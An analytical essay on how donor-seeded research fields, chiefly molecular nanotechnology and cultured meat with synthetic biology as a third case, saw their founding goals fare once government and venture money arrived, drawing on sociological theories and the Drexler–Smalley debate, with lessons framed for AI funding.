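# When philanthropy seeds a research field and commercial hype takes it over: nanotechnology, cultured meat, synthetic biology and the lessons for AI

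## How outside donors start a field, and how to tell whether their goal survived

Nonprofits, private donors and advocates helped to start nanotechnology, cultured meat and synthetic biology as research fields for public purposes. Government agencies, start-ups and investors brought much larger sums to all three, along with their own aims. What happened to the founders' purposes matters to anyone who funds a young science, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), where some donors and investors funded research organisations in the hope of making AI safer and may have helped to make it more powerful sooner. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, includes molecular nanotechnology among its cases. Muehlhauser chose the cases partly because they resembled the small field of AI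 risk as it stood in mid-2016.

Cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, has advanced a long way as a technology but barely exists as the food source it was meant to become. Jason Matheny founded the nonprofit New Harvest in 2004, and its *Our Story* gives the original purpose as advancing the technology "so as to provide a healthier, less polluting, and more humane food source". *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* (Ataman, 2026) reported that Upside launched its chicken in California restaurants, corporate campuses and university dining halls in November 2026. The product is a blend that includes soy protein and pea fibre. Upside puts its capacity at more than one million pounds a year, while US producers turn out over 40 billion pounds of chicken, so Upside could supply roughly one pound in forty thousand. *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry*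 (The Week, 2026), published six days before the launch was reported, described a sector that investors had largely deserted.

### What donors do when they start a field

A research field is a group of people who work on related problems, judge one another's results, train newcomers and can seek funding under a shared name. Seeding is the early money, advocacy or organising that helps a field form before governments or companies pay for it. Muehlhauser concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

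The Foresight Institute, the nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology from 1986, tried many of the ways a donor can start a field. It held its first research conference in Palo Alto in October 1989. In 1993 it gave its first Feynman Prize, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, to a doctoral student who had modelled a molecular tool. Since 1996 it has offered $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, but two decades later nobody had claimed the money. A donor who offers such a prize pays nothing until someone succeeds, and researchers learn exactly what the donor wants.

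In cultured meat, persuasion came before money. Matheny spoke with the Dutch agriculture minister in October 2004. New Harvest's *Worlds First In Vitro Meat Symposium* (2014) describes a meeting in Norway in April 2008, where over 50 scientists and representatives of nonprofits gathered to agree on the main scientific obstacles and look for funds. The first grants were small. New Harvest gave $7,000 in 2007 to Henk Haagsman, the principal grant-writer of a Dutch research project, and $50,000 in 2015 to Mark Post's laboratory for work on feeding cells without animal serum. By April 2022 its research grants had reached $3.2 million. New Harvest's *Convincing the world to take cultured meat seriously* gives the donor's own estimate that this money drew in well over $17 million of further grants from other nonprofits and government agencies. A single $10 million award from the US Department of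 Agriculture to Tufts University presumably makes up most of that, and Tufts might have won the award anyway.

### What each kind of funder expects back

A grant-maker gives money away to advance a purpose. It may ask for reports or open publication, but it owns no part of the result.

Venture capital investors buy shares in young companies and want to sell them within about a decade. Most companies in a venture fund return little, so the investors want every one to have some chance of enormous growth. A product that would do a lot of good at a thin profit is a poor fit for such a fund. When a company floats on the stock market, it sells shares to the general public, and these new owners want the price to rise and can sell on any trading day. Officials who run government programmes seldom seek a profit, but they answer to legislators, who may want jobs, medicines, weapons or a lead over a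 rival country.

In practice the categories overlap. New Harvest co-founded two companies, which then found venture investors. The Dutch state's investment body, Invest-NL, took part in a $17.6 million funding round for Post's company, Mosa Meat, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin provided most of the money for Post's first hamburger, in 2013, as a grant.

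### Three technologies and their first backers

The US government defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Foresight used the word for molecular manufacturing, a narrower and much more ambitious idea proposed by its co-founder Eric Drexler, in which machines would build products by placing molecules precisely. Its stated aim was to secure the benefits of such machines and avoid the harm that careless or malicious people could do with them. But others always used the word too. By November 1987, a British trade journal was reporting on funding for "nanotechnology" defined by size alone, and US agencies, including the National Science Foundation, were already paying for university work on very small structures. When the US government announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000, it adopted much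 the same broad definition.

To make cultured meat, technicians take a small sample of animal cells and feed it amino acids, sugars, fats, vitamins and salts in a tank until there is enough to harvest. New Harvest was the first nonprofit devoted to the idea, but governments had funded work on it earlier. Matheny became interested after reading about a NASA-funded project to grow goldfish meat for astronauts. The Dutch government then funded its own research from May 2005 to April 2009. New Harvest believes that Matheny's talk with the minister played a key role in that decision, but it also says that Dutch officials had already heard of cultured meat from a local advocate, Willem van Eelen. We don't know how much credit the nonprofit deserves.

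Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to design and build biological systems, such as yeast with genes rewritten to make a drug ingredient. It has no single founding nonprofit comparable to Foresight in nanotechnology. Its best-known charitable backer is the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which in 2004 granted $42.6 million for a project to make the malaria drug artemisinin with engineered microbes, cheaply enough for patients in poor countries. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had also supported early work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 2006 the US National Science Foundation began to fund a research centre shared by several universities. A founding goal in synthetic biology therefore belongs to a project more than to the field as a whole.

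### Four checks on a founding goal

A founding goal is the public purpose that a field's first backers gave in writing for funding it. Four questions help to establish whether it survived:

1. Did the founders write the goal down?
2. What share of the field's money still serves it?
3. Does any organisation still work for it?
4. Has anyone achieved it?

The wording matters because founders and their successors later describe their purposes differently. New Harvest now introduces itself with a vision of a world in which nobody needs to farm animals for food, which is much broader than its 2004 sentence. Matheny had yet another motive. Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded, after a conversation with New Harvest's then director Isha Datar, that he was an animal activist who saw cultured meat as a way to reduce suffering. The state of cultured meat in 2026 is a plain failure judged by the vision,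 but a fair success judged by the promise to advance a technology. Other backers may also have had different goals from the start. NASA, for example, wanted to feed astronauts, so it can't be accused of abandoning animal welfare.

Nanotechnology has the starkest figures on how much of a field's money goes to the original goal. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the subject in June 2015 in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (a near-synonym for molecular manufacturing). Foresight's revenue in 2013 was $814,135, while the US budget for 2015 gave the NNI more than $1.5 billion, over 1,800 times as much. GiveWell found no focused research effort towards the original goal. The ratio is rough, because Foresight also spent money on other things and some government-funded work, such as building shapes out of DNA, could turn out to help. A small share can also mislead, because one per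 cent of a huge field's money may buy more research than all of a tiny field's.

Cultured meat is harder to judge on this count. GFI puts total investment since 2016 at $3.4 billion, about a thousand times what New Harvest had given in research grants by 2022. But that money went to companies working on what New Harvest wanted, and whether it serves the goal depends on what those companies sell. The Australian company Vow, which GFI credits with the largest cultured-meat plant in the world, sells foie gras made from quail cells. That may be a sensible way to start a business, but it spares few farm animals.

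Both nonprofits still exist, but both have changed. At the end of 2020, New Harvest replaced its mission of building the field with one of maximising the field's positive impact. On its twentieth anniversary, in 2024, it acknowledged that the benefits were still years away, and Datar wrote that she was concerned about "loss of mission" in the field. Foresight was holding workshops on AI and blockchains by 2017. An organisation's survival is weak evidence that its goal survived in the field, because a nonprofit with a handful of staff can keep the same purpose for decades while everyone else pursues other goals.

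A demonstration falls well short of achieving the goal. Post's €250,000 hamburger proved that people could grow meat from cells, but a food source also needs volume and a price that shoppers will pay. By early 2026, on GFI's count, seven companies had permission to sell cultured meat, and it was legal to sell in Singapore, the United States and Australia. Upside says it now charges restaurants about what premium organic chicken costs. The founding sentence also contains the words "less polluting", and whether cultured meat pollutes less will depend largely on how factories that nobody has built yet get their energy.

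The four answers can conflict. In 2015, nanotechnology had a written founding goal and a nonprofit still promoting it, but almost none of the money and no molecular factory. Cultured meat has a written goal, a nonprofit still committed to it and billions spent on the right product, but still very little meat. Funding can also stop and a project team break up because the goal was met, as when chemists have learned to make the drug a donor paid them to develop. Achievement should therefore count for more than the share of money when a goal has an end point, but when it has none, as with keeping a technology safe, the share of money and the number of people still working on it are better evidence.

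### Why a missed goal does not convict the investors

Anyone who blames commerce for a missed goal has to show that the goal was achievable and that people or money left it for commercial reasons. They also have to explain what would have happened without the investors.

GiveWell found no scientific consensus that molecular manufacturing is possible even in principle. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but would not rely on them to predict what future factories could do. A Royal Society report found no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Three explanations for the field's slow progress have little to do with companies. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, while Drexler blamed disagreement about feasibility and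 about which route to take. Muehlhauser suggests that advocates courted the general public before they had done much technical work and disparaged chemists in related fields, who became opponents. He calls this explanation only plausible and warns that he studied the case less thoroughly than others.

Cultured meat's troubles have too many possible causes to single one out. The Financial Times, as quoted by The Week, blamed high costs, slow regulation, consumer scepticism and the difficulty of scaling up. Florida and Texas have also banned the product. Bruce Friedrich, who founded GFI, argues in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026) that the science is sound and the companies mainly lack clear rules and capital for factories, so any failure to match the price of ordinary meat will be a failure of execution. His view needs discounting because he has spent a decade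 promoting the technology. But if he is right, the goal suffered because investors left, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that they took it over. Company closures don't show which explanation is correct. *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Upside confirmed its interest in its failed rival's factory, which a sceptic could read as a sign of a doomed product and Friedrich as a sign of a shortage of money.

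### Why the evidence differs from field to field

The records a field leaves depend on who paid for it. Much of nanotechnology's history is an argument over what "nanotechnology" means, followed by public spending under an act of Congress. Definitions, statutes, budgets and interviews with participants document the argument and the spending well, but they are a poor guide to what scientists did in the lab.

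Most cultured-meat companies are private and do not publish their accounts. Friedrich quotes an adviser, Zak Weston, who has reviewed cost analyses from five of them and believes they could match the price of conventional meat in full-sized factories. Outsiders cannot check this, so they have to rely on fieldwork, in which a researcher spends months or years among the scientists and promoters, and on techno-economic analysis, which uses an engineering model to estimate what a product would cost to make at scale. The reliability of that estimate depends on the model's assumptions about factories that do not exist.

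In synthetic biology, the malaria project is documented from grant to product. Amyris, the start-up that did much of the work, later went public, so US law required it to publish its sales, losses and risks. These records are excellent, but they cover only one project and one company. For AI, many of the grants and investments are on public record, along with the donors' reasons. It is much harder to establish how this funding affected capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.

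These differences call for some caution in comparing the fields. Cultured meat may look more troubled than nanotechnology partly because a researcher lived among its scientists and heard doubts that budget tables don't show.

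## Theories of why a field's goal changes when larger money arrives

Sociologists, organisation theorists and legal scholars have described at least five ways a field can lose its founding goal as it grows. Most were writing about other subjects, such as Scottish anatomists or drug patents, so applying their ideas to donors and start-ups takes some inference. The ideas are still useful because they imply different things about who left the field, who joined it and whether the money came before the change.

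### How insiders push founders out

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treated new fields much as sociologists treat political protest. They defined a movement as an organised effort to change what researchers study or how they study it, against resistance from colleagues. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, lists their four propositions. Movements are more likely to begin when high-status researchers are unhappy with prevailing ideas. They are more likely to succeed if they have money and jobs to offer, places to meet recruits, and a way of describing their ideas that appeals to people already in the field. A nonprofit with a grand idea usually has no laboratories or professorships, so it has to win over people who have them and who also have reputations to protect.

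A movement can succeed without the people who began it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to exclude rivals by deciding who and what counts as science. They do this by stressing features that their own work has and a rival's lacks. Those who succeed gain jobs, grants and public trust, and their rivals come to be seen as amateurs or cranks.

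In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists argued that phrenology, which claimed to read character from bumps on the skull, was too vague to test. They also argued that its promoters had religious ambitions and appealed to public opinion rather than to experts. George Combe, the city's leading phrenologist, failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section for his subject. Scientists took some phrenological ideas into physiological psychology but did not accept Combe as one of their own.

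The anatomists had professional reasons for shutting phrenology out, but they also had scientific ones. Combe claimed that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was only an "estimative" science.

Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, see a similar exclusion in nanotechnology. Once the NNI had made the label valuable, it became common to call Drexler's molecular manufacturing science fiction. Stine Grodal has also studied the field's changing boundaries. If boundary work explains how founders lose out, attacks on them should grow when the money arrives and come mainly from scientists who compete for it. Equally harsh criticism from ten years earlier, or from people with nothing to gain, would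 count against the explanation. So would evidence that founders kept their seats on grant committees.

### How promises become obligations

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people who develop a technology turn promises into requirements. When an engineer says that a technology has a great future, firms and ministries can't tell whether that is true, but they pay for research because they see rivals taking it seriously and don't want to fall behind. The engineers who take the money must then produce what was at first only a hope. He saw this happen in membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. One interviewee took a university researcher's work on the technology's history as a sign that the technology mattered. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argued more generally that expectations steer research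 and attract money.

If funders side with those who promise results soon, work that may take fifty years can stop counting as part of the field. *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (Selin, 2007) argued that a definition based on size lacked charisma, and that extravagant promises gave the field the excitement and legitimacy it needed. People in the field later used the word for nearer-term work so that they could begin to deliver. *Time Matters* (Selin, 2006) drew on 17 interviews to show that people disagreed about what nanotechnology was partly because they disagreed about when it would arrive. A director of the California Nanotechnology Initiative told Selin that people in politics were more willing than scientists to give dates, while others insisted that the technology was already commercial.

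If this account is right, researchers will drop long-term work as their promised deadlines approach, and those who miss the deadlines will lose money or standing. The evidence is mixed. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) followed two cycles of hype and disappointment over a method of turning plant matter into gas. Outside circumstances shaped expectations more than earlier expectations did, which is a problem for the idea that promises bind. Rip and Voß also recall Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway" of the 1990s. When projects failed, governments blamed particular circumstances and invested in more projects, and nobody had to answer for the original promise.

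### How one name covers many kinds of work

An umbrella term is a broad label under which researchers seek funding for different kinds of work. According to Rip and Voß, scientists offer such a label as a sort of sales pitch, while officials look for promising research that they can tie to a public need. When both settle on the same term, funding follows, and anyone already doing related work has good reason to adopt the term.

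In the 1990s many scientists who worked at the nanoscale were happy to call their subject materials science or supramolecular chemistry. The winners of the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics had invented a microscope that is now considered a milestone in nanotechnology, but they described their work as surface science. After the NNI's launch, scientists used the word "nanotechnology" more often in funding proposals, and more institutes put it in their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

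A founding goal can fade under an umbrella term without anyone attacking the founders, because it becomes one of many projects with an equal claim to the name, and most of the others are easier. People can also broaden or narrow the label to suit the occasion. Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues, in *Expansions of Nanotechnology*, note that people apply "nano" to a very wide range of research when they promise benefits, but present the same technologies as not very revolutionary when they discuss risk.

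A historian can test the umbrella explanation by looking up what the newcomers worked on before they joined. Most of the sudden growth should come from people who carried on with much the same experiments under a new name. If most newcomers had changed subject to pursue the founding goal, the explanation would be wrong.

### How organisations come to serve whoever pays

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation has to satisfy whoever controls the resources it can't do without. The fewer alternatives it has, the more it must comply. A laboratory can change its purpose without being ordered to, because its managers learn which proposals win money and hire people who can write them. After some years, its staff are suited to the funder's aims.

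In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described a related process, which he called the displacement of goals. Officials can become so attached to a rule that following it becomes an end in itself. A nonprofit could come to treat fundraising the same way. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic case study of an organisation that made concessions to outsiders. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency set up in 1933 to develop a poor region, brought established farming interests into its work to gain the local support it needed. Those interests then shifted its agricultural policies in their favour.

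Dependence on a funder can also push research toward public purposes. Rip and Voß compare two Dutch programmes that relied on public money. NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, NanoNextNL, had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and was under political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on risk-related research.

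If dependence is the cause, an organisation's work should change after its income does, in the direction the new funder wants. Organisations with an endowment or many small donors should change least. The order of events matters because investors may pick groups that were already changing in the direction they wanted.

### How too many owners can block a goal

In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned of a "tragedy of the anticommons" in biomedical research. An anticommons is a resource that goes underused because many owners can each keep everyone else out. It is the opposite of a commons, such as a shared pasture, which people overuse because nobody can keep anyone else out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product needs licences from ten patent holders and that each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing. The chance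 that all ten agree is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty patent holders, it drops to about 12%.

In an anticommons, where many rights holders can each block others' work, everyone may still want the founding goal but be unable to get permission to pursue it. New Harvest has warned of this danger in cultured meat. Blaming an anticommons for a field's troubles requires evidence of specific projects that stopped or stalled because they couldn't get a licence.

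Heller and Eisenberg offered little evidence that this was happening, so others looked for it. *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003) reported on 70 interviews with people at biotechnology firms, drug companies and universities about patents on research tools. About fifteen years after the original warning, *Whither the Research Anticommons?* reviewed surveys of researchers along with changes in patent law and public funding, and concluded that the predicted anticommons had not appeared to any significant extent.

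### When the members change but nobody's mind does

The share of a field's research groups working for its founding goal can fall even if nobody changes their mind. If a field has ten groups, all funded by donors and working for that goal, and ninety commercially funded groups join to work on something else, the share falls from 100% to 10%.

The same 10% can come about in quite different ways, as the table shows. All its numbers are invented.

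| What happened | Original groups still on the goal | Newcomers on the goal | Total on the goal | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers bring other aims | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Nobody joins and nine original groups switch | 1 of 10 | none | 1 | 10% |
| All the original groups switch, but some newcomers take up the goal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Half the original groups switch, and more newcomers take up the goal | 5 of 10 | 25 of 90 | 30 | 30% |

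A fall in the share of groups pursuing a field's original goal doesn't show whether the original groups abandoned it or newcomers with other goals joined the field. Suppose a field starts with ten groups, all working on the goal, and ninety more arrive. If five of the original groups switch to other goals and 25 newcomers take up the original one, its share falls from 100% to 30%, even though the number of groups working on it triples. The goal's share of spending can fall further. If all ten original groups keep the goal, no newcomers adopt it, and each newcomer spends ten times as much as each original group, the goal receives about 1% of spending (10 parts in 910), though the original groups have lost no funding. A historian therefore has to identify each original group and find out what it worked on before and after the money came.

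American recycling shows how newcomers can bring a different purpose to a field. *Legitimating Nascent Collective Identities* (Wry, Lounsbury and Glynn, 2011) recounts that activists with anticapitalist ideals set up the first recycling centres of the 1970s. Cliff Case, the founder of the National Recycling Coalition, later courted waste-hauling companies, which saw a way to make money from the rounds they already ran. Some recyclers resisted, but once the haulers joined, the trade and business press began to take recycling seriously. By contrast, the Danish founders of Dogme, a movement for simple, low-technology films, disowned the label when Hollywood directors such as Steven Spielberg showed an interest, and the movement stalled and then shrank. The paper uses these cases to illustrate a theory of how new groups win acceptance, so they are suggestive at best about what happens to founding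 goals.

New members can also lead a field's original members to change their aims. If ninety new groups join a field of ten, the newcomers will hire most of the graduates and referee most of the papers. The original groups may find that the committee judging their next grant application has no interest in their aim.

### What commercial money and hype can do for a founding goal

A field sometimes can't reach its goal without commercial money. Donors can pay to show that something works, as Brin did with Post's hamburger, but few can pay for the factories needed to produce a new food source or a cheap drug. Investors will build them and bear the losses while costs come down if they expect a profit later. Recycling activists similarly needed the haulers' lorries. *Whither the Research Anticommons?* makes a similar case for patents, arguing that as public research funding declines, more patenting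 may be necessary to attract private investment.

This defence of commerce holds only if companies have to achieve the founding goal, or come close to it, to make a profit. A company that sells luxury foie gras may learn to run large tanks cheaply and move on to ordinary meat, or it may find that foie gras is more profitable and keep selling that instead.

There is also a case for hype. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many technical ventures depend on expectations for momentum, especially before a product has proved its worth. Part of the reason is that one company's investment often pays off only if another company invests too. Suppose a factory builder and an equipment supplier must each invest $1 million, and each gets back $3 million if both invest and nothing otherwise. Investing makes sense for either company only if it thinks the chance of the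 other investing is above one in three. If both put that chance at 20%, neither invests, and a sound project goes unbuilt. A bold public promise that raises both estimates to 50% leads both to invest, which helps make the promise true.

A promise cannot make an impossible machine work, however, and a vague one may not coordinate anybody, so hype is easiest to defend when it names a product, a buyer and a date. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* studied organic electronics and drug delivery, two fields with open-ended nanotechnology promises. These promises influenced policy debates, but companies held back because nobody had specified what customers would want. Rip and Voß describe much the same pattern in nanotechnology as a whole. Governments raced to fund it, but no comparable race to innovate followed, and venture capitalists began to withdraw after the first enthusiasm of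 the early and mid-2000s.

### Why several explanations can fit the same facts

Suppose a field's founder disappears from its conference programmes five years after government funding begins. Insiders may have driven the founder out, or newcomers may have filled the programme with other subjects. The organisers may have wanted to please a sponsor, or the founder's idea may have failed in the laboratory. More than one of these explanations may be true, and we can't tell which from theory alone. Grant records, interviews and criticisms with known dates can rule some of them out.

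Theories of funding also cannot settle whether the original goal was feasible or what would have happened without the investors. Historians can only estimate what would have happened by making comparisons, for instance with a country where the money came later or a research group that turned it down. Even a complete explanation of why a field changed its goal would not show whether the new goal was worse, since some goals, such as those of phrenology, are now widely seen as worth abandoning.

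## Nanotechnology in documents and interviews: how the founders lost the word

Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. That year he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute, and in the book's last pages he told curious readers to contact it. Two decades later, "nanotechnology" was the name of a multibillion-dollar US research programme that excluded Drexler's proposal, and Foresight had rewritten its mission.

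### What Drexler and Foresight set out to do

Chemists usually make things by mixing vast numbers of molecules and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would control which molecules met, and where. A tiny device would hold a reactive molecule against an exact spot on a workpiece until the two bonded, then fetch the next molecule. Larger devices would join these parts into bigger ones, and eventually into products large enough for people to hold. He called the smallest devices assemblers and, later, the whole process molecular manufacturing.

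In *Engines of Creation*, assemblers could also copy themselves, so a few could soon multiply into enough to make goods very cheaply. Drexler expected great wealth, much longer lives through cell repair, and settlements in space. He also warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume everything alive, a disaster he called "gray goo".

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, trace the idea of nanotechnology to 1977, when Drexler's interest in space colonies led him to think about the molecular machinery inside living cells. He did not come across Richard Feynman's 1959 talk on arranging matter at the atomic scale until 1979. In his first paper on the subject, in 1981, he presented that largely forgotten talk as the origin of the idea. Drexler was then an unknown engineer, and crediting Feynman gave his proposal a famous physicist's authority.

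Foresight aimed both to promote molecular manufacturing and to guard against its dangers. These aims fitted together because Drexler thought somebody would build the machines sooner or later, so trying to stop them made no sense, but regulation might prevent the worst outcomes. A donor who supported Foresight out of concern about the dangers was therefore also paying to promote the technology. Drexler lectured across the United States and taught a ten-week course at Stanford in 1988. In 1991 he and some Silicon Valley executives set up a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, to make small research grants.

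### How the meaning changed between 1986 and 2005

Granqvist and Laurila, two Finnish management researchers, studied how people "framed" nanotechnology, or presented it in ways that made some actions seem sensible and others not. In spring 2006 they interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and members of Drexler's circle, whom they call futurists. They then read 52 issues of Foresight's newsletter, 262 news items, editorials and letters from the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories from major US publications.

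They used the interviews mainly as a source of leads, because people tend to tidy up their memories of events once they know the outcome. The documents have gaps too. The items from *Science* start in 1991 and the hearings in 1992, so the history of the first five years rests largely on press coverage and the founders' own newsletter.

In those early years, the press mostly presented nanotechnology as Drexler did, and many of the articles were reviews of science-fiction novels. Few scientists had heard of the idea, and those who had tended to think it was science fiction. By March 1990, Foresight's newsletter was already complaining about the word's "broader, British meaning", which was based only on size. Drexler was one of two participants out of fifteen who spoke for molecular approaches at a workshop on miniaturisation held by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In 1992 he told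 a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore that molecular manufacturing could solve pollution problems.

During the 1990s some prominent scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology". The most important was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley gave keynote speeches at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997, and the physicist Steven Chu gave one in 1998. These appearances made Foresight look respectable, but they also showed officials that they could fund famous scientists under the name "nanotechnology".

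A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a new name helped scientists get the money they needed. Congress was on course to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and a nanotechnology programme was a way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences again. A physicist who took part recalled that working researchers had hyped the subject "way beyond Drexler" to win funding. In 1998 Peterson wrote in the Foresight newsletter that "sexy terminology gets picked up by wannabes looking for funding", and she expected that Foresight would have to keep changing its terms. The next year the newsletter encouraged members to try other words on researchers and officials and report their reactions.

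President Clinton announced the NNI in January 2000, in a speech that mentioned Feynman and arranging atoms one by one, but the programme covered almost any research at the nanoscale. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila, "It's nice to have something so broad that failure is not an option." It is awkward for a government to promise something as specific as an assembler, because the effort to build one can fail.

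Three months after the announcement, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. Scientists had used Drexler's excitement about nanotechnology to win the programme, which Drexler's warnings now threatened. They had recently watched a public backlash against genetically modified food in Europe. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, told *Science* that researchers should divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Pressure grew in 2002, when Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a best-selling novel about escaped nanomachines with a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies.

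Foresight's warnings briefly restored its influence. Peterson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a congressional hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology in April 2003, and long-term dangers dominated the discussion. But no futurist took part in the NNI's large workshop on the same subject that December. The workshop's report covered risks from nanomaterials, unequal access to the technology and the need for education. The government had accepted that it should fund research on nanotechnology's risks, which was part of what Foresight wanted, but its main concern was now toxic particles rather than runaway machines.

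Foresight also adjusted. Drexler and Peterson decided to talk less about self-replication to be taken seriously. In October 2005 the institute relaunched itself with a mission to "ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology" and added short-term applications to its interests. The official definition of nanotechnology was broad enough that this mission could cover both safer sunscreen and molecular factories.

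### How the founders helped to widen the field

In the sociologist Stine Grodal's (2018) account, the founders played a more active part in losing the word. She followed five groups from the early 1980s to 2005: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers. She distinguished the field's social boundary, which determines who belongs, from its symbolic boundary, which determines what counts as nanotechnology. Futurists and officials formed the core of the field and at first widened both boundaries themselves to attract money and public standing.

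The money then drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, some of whom stretched the definition further to make the field grow. Futurists and officials came to see this as a threat to their identity and access to resources. They reversed course and tried to narrow the definition, which they used to challenge newcomers' claims to belong. Groups with little attachment to the field went on using the name when it suited them.

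Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, studied the same five-way mix from 1986 to 2005 and asked why the field gave up on molecular manufacturing. They found that the strategies that recruited supporters for this goal also helped replace it with less ambitious ones. The participants in nanotechnology kept changing, whereas scholars of such fields, they argue, often assume that participants stay the same and that goals readily turn into actions.

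Granqvist and Laurila's history contains plausible examples of this mechanism. Foresight had no large laboratories, so it needed scientists. It could attract them with a conference open to many kinds of work, but most would then return to their own research. It could interest politicians by promising cleaner factories, but officials who want those can fund many things that are easier than an assembler. A stricter nonprofit might have kept its goal intact but stayed very small. On this account, the founders faced a dilemma, and the goal could have faded without anyone acting in bad faith.

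The studies partly disagree about who excluded whom. Granqvist and Laurila describe scientists pushing futurists out, while Grodal places scientists among the later arrivals whom futurists and officials tried to police. Part of the difference may come from classification, since a prominent chemist who helps to design a federal programme could be counted as either a scientist or an official. The studies are also not fully independent evidence, because they cover much the same people and years, and Grodal worked on several of them.

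### Why companies claimed the label or avoided it

Grodal also studied company executives with Granqvist and the management researcher Jennifer Woolley. They collected the data for *Hedging Your Bets* (Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, 2013) while executives were still deciding whether to call their firms nanotechnology companies, so hindsight was less likely to affect their answers. Some executives claimed the label, others avoided it, and many hedged by using it with only some audiences.

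Technical ability alone did not explain whether a firm used the label. Some firms used it without the relevant abilities, and some that had them avoided it. Executives also weighed how vague the word seemed and what it would signal to outsiders, and they worried about a credibility gap, in which the label would promise more than the firm could show. Usage had become loose. In earlier work, Woolley found that only 298 of the 1,682 firms listed in five nanotechnology directories, or about 18%, had nanotechnology capabilities. Even those capabilities involved working at the official scale, not building assemblers.

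Companies probably did little to take the word from Drexler, because its meaning had already changed by the time most of them wanted to use it. In Granqvist and Laurila's sample of news stories, popular culture dominated the coverage through the 1990s, and business took over only after 2000. By then, scientists seeking grants and officials seeking a programme had done most of the broadening, and investors and start-ups went on to use the word even more loosely.

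### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

By 2003 Smalley was both a leading champion of nanotechnology and the best-known critic of Drexler's version. In *Scientific American* in 2001 he had raised two objections to machines that build with individual atoms. The "fat fingers" problem was that such a machine would have to control the atoms around the reaction as well as the one it was placing, and there wouldn't be room for all the fingers this required. The "sticky fingers" problem was that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

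Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed that December with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need no separate handling. He added that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, already did precise chemistry without fingers.

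Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this left Drexler with a dilemma. Known enzymes work in water, and living things have never used them to make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. If Drexler's machines also worked in water, they could build little beyond the materials of biology. Otherwise they needed a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

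Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no swarms of roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a fixed arrangement and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a step gave the wrong product, a designer could change the position, the molecules or the chemical groups next to them, or choose something else to build. Smalley, unpersuaded, wrote that reacting atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions, and that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction nobody wanted. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list".

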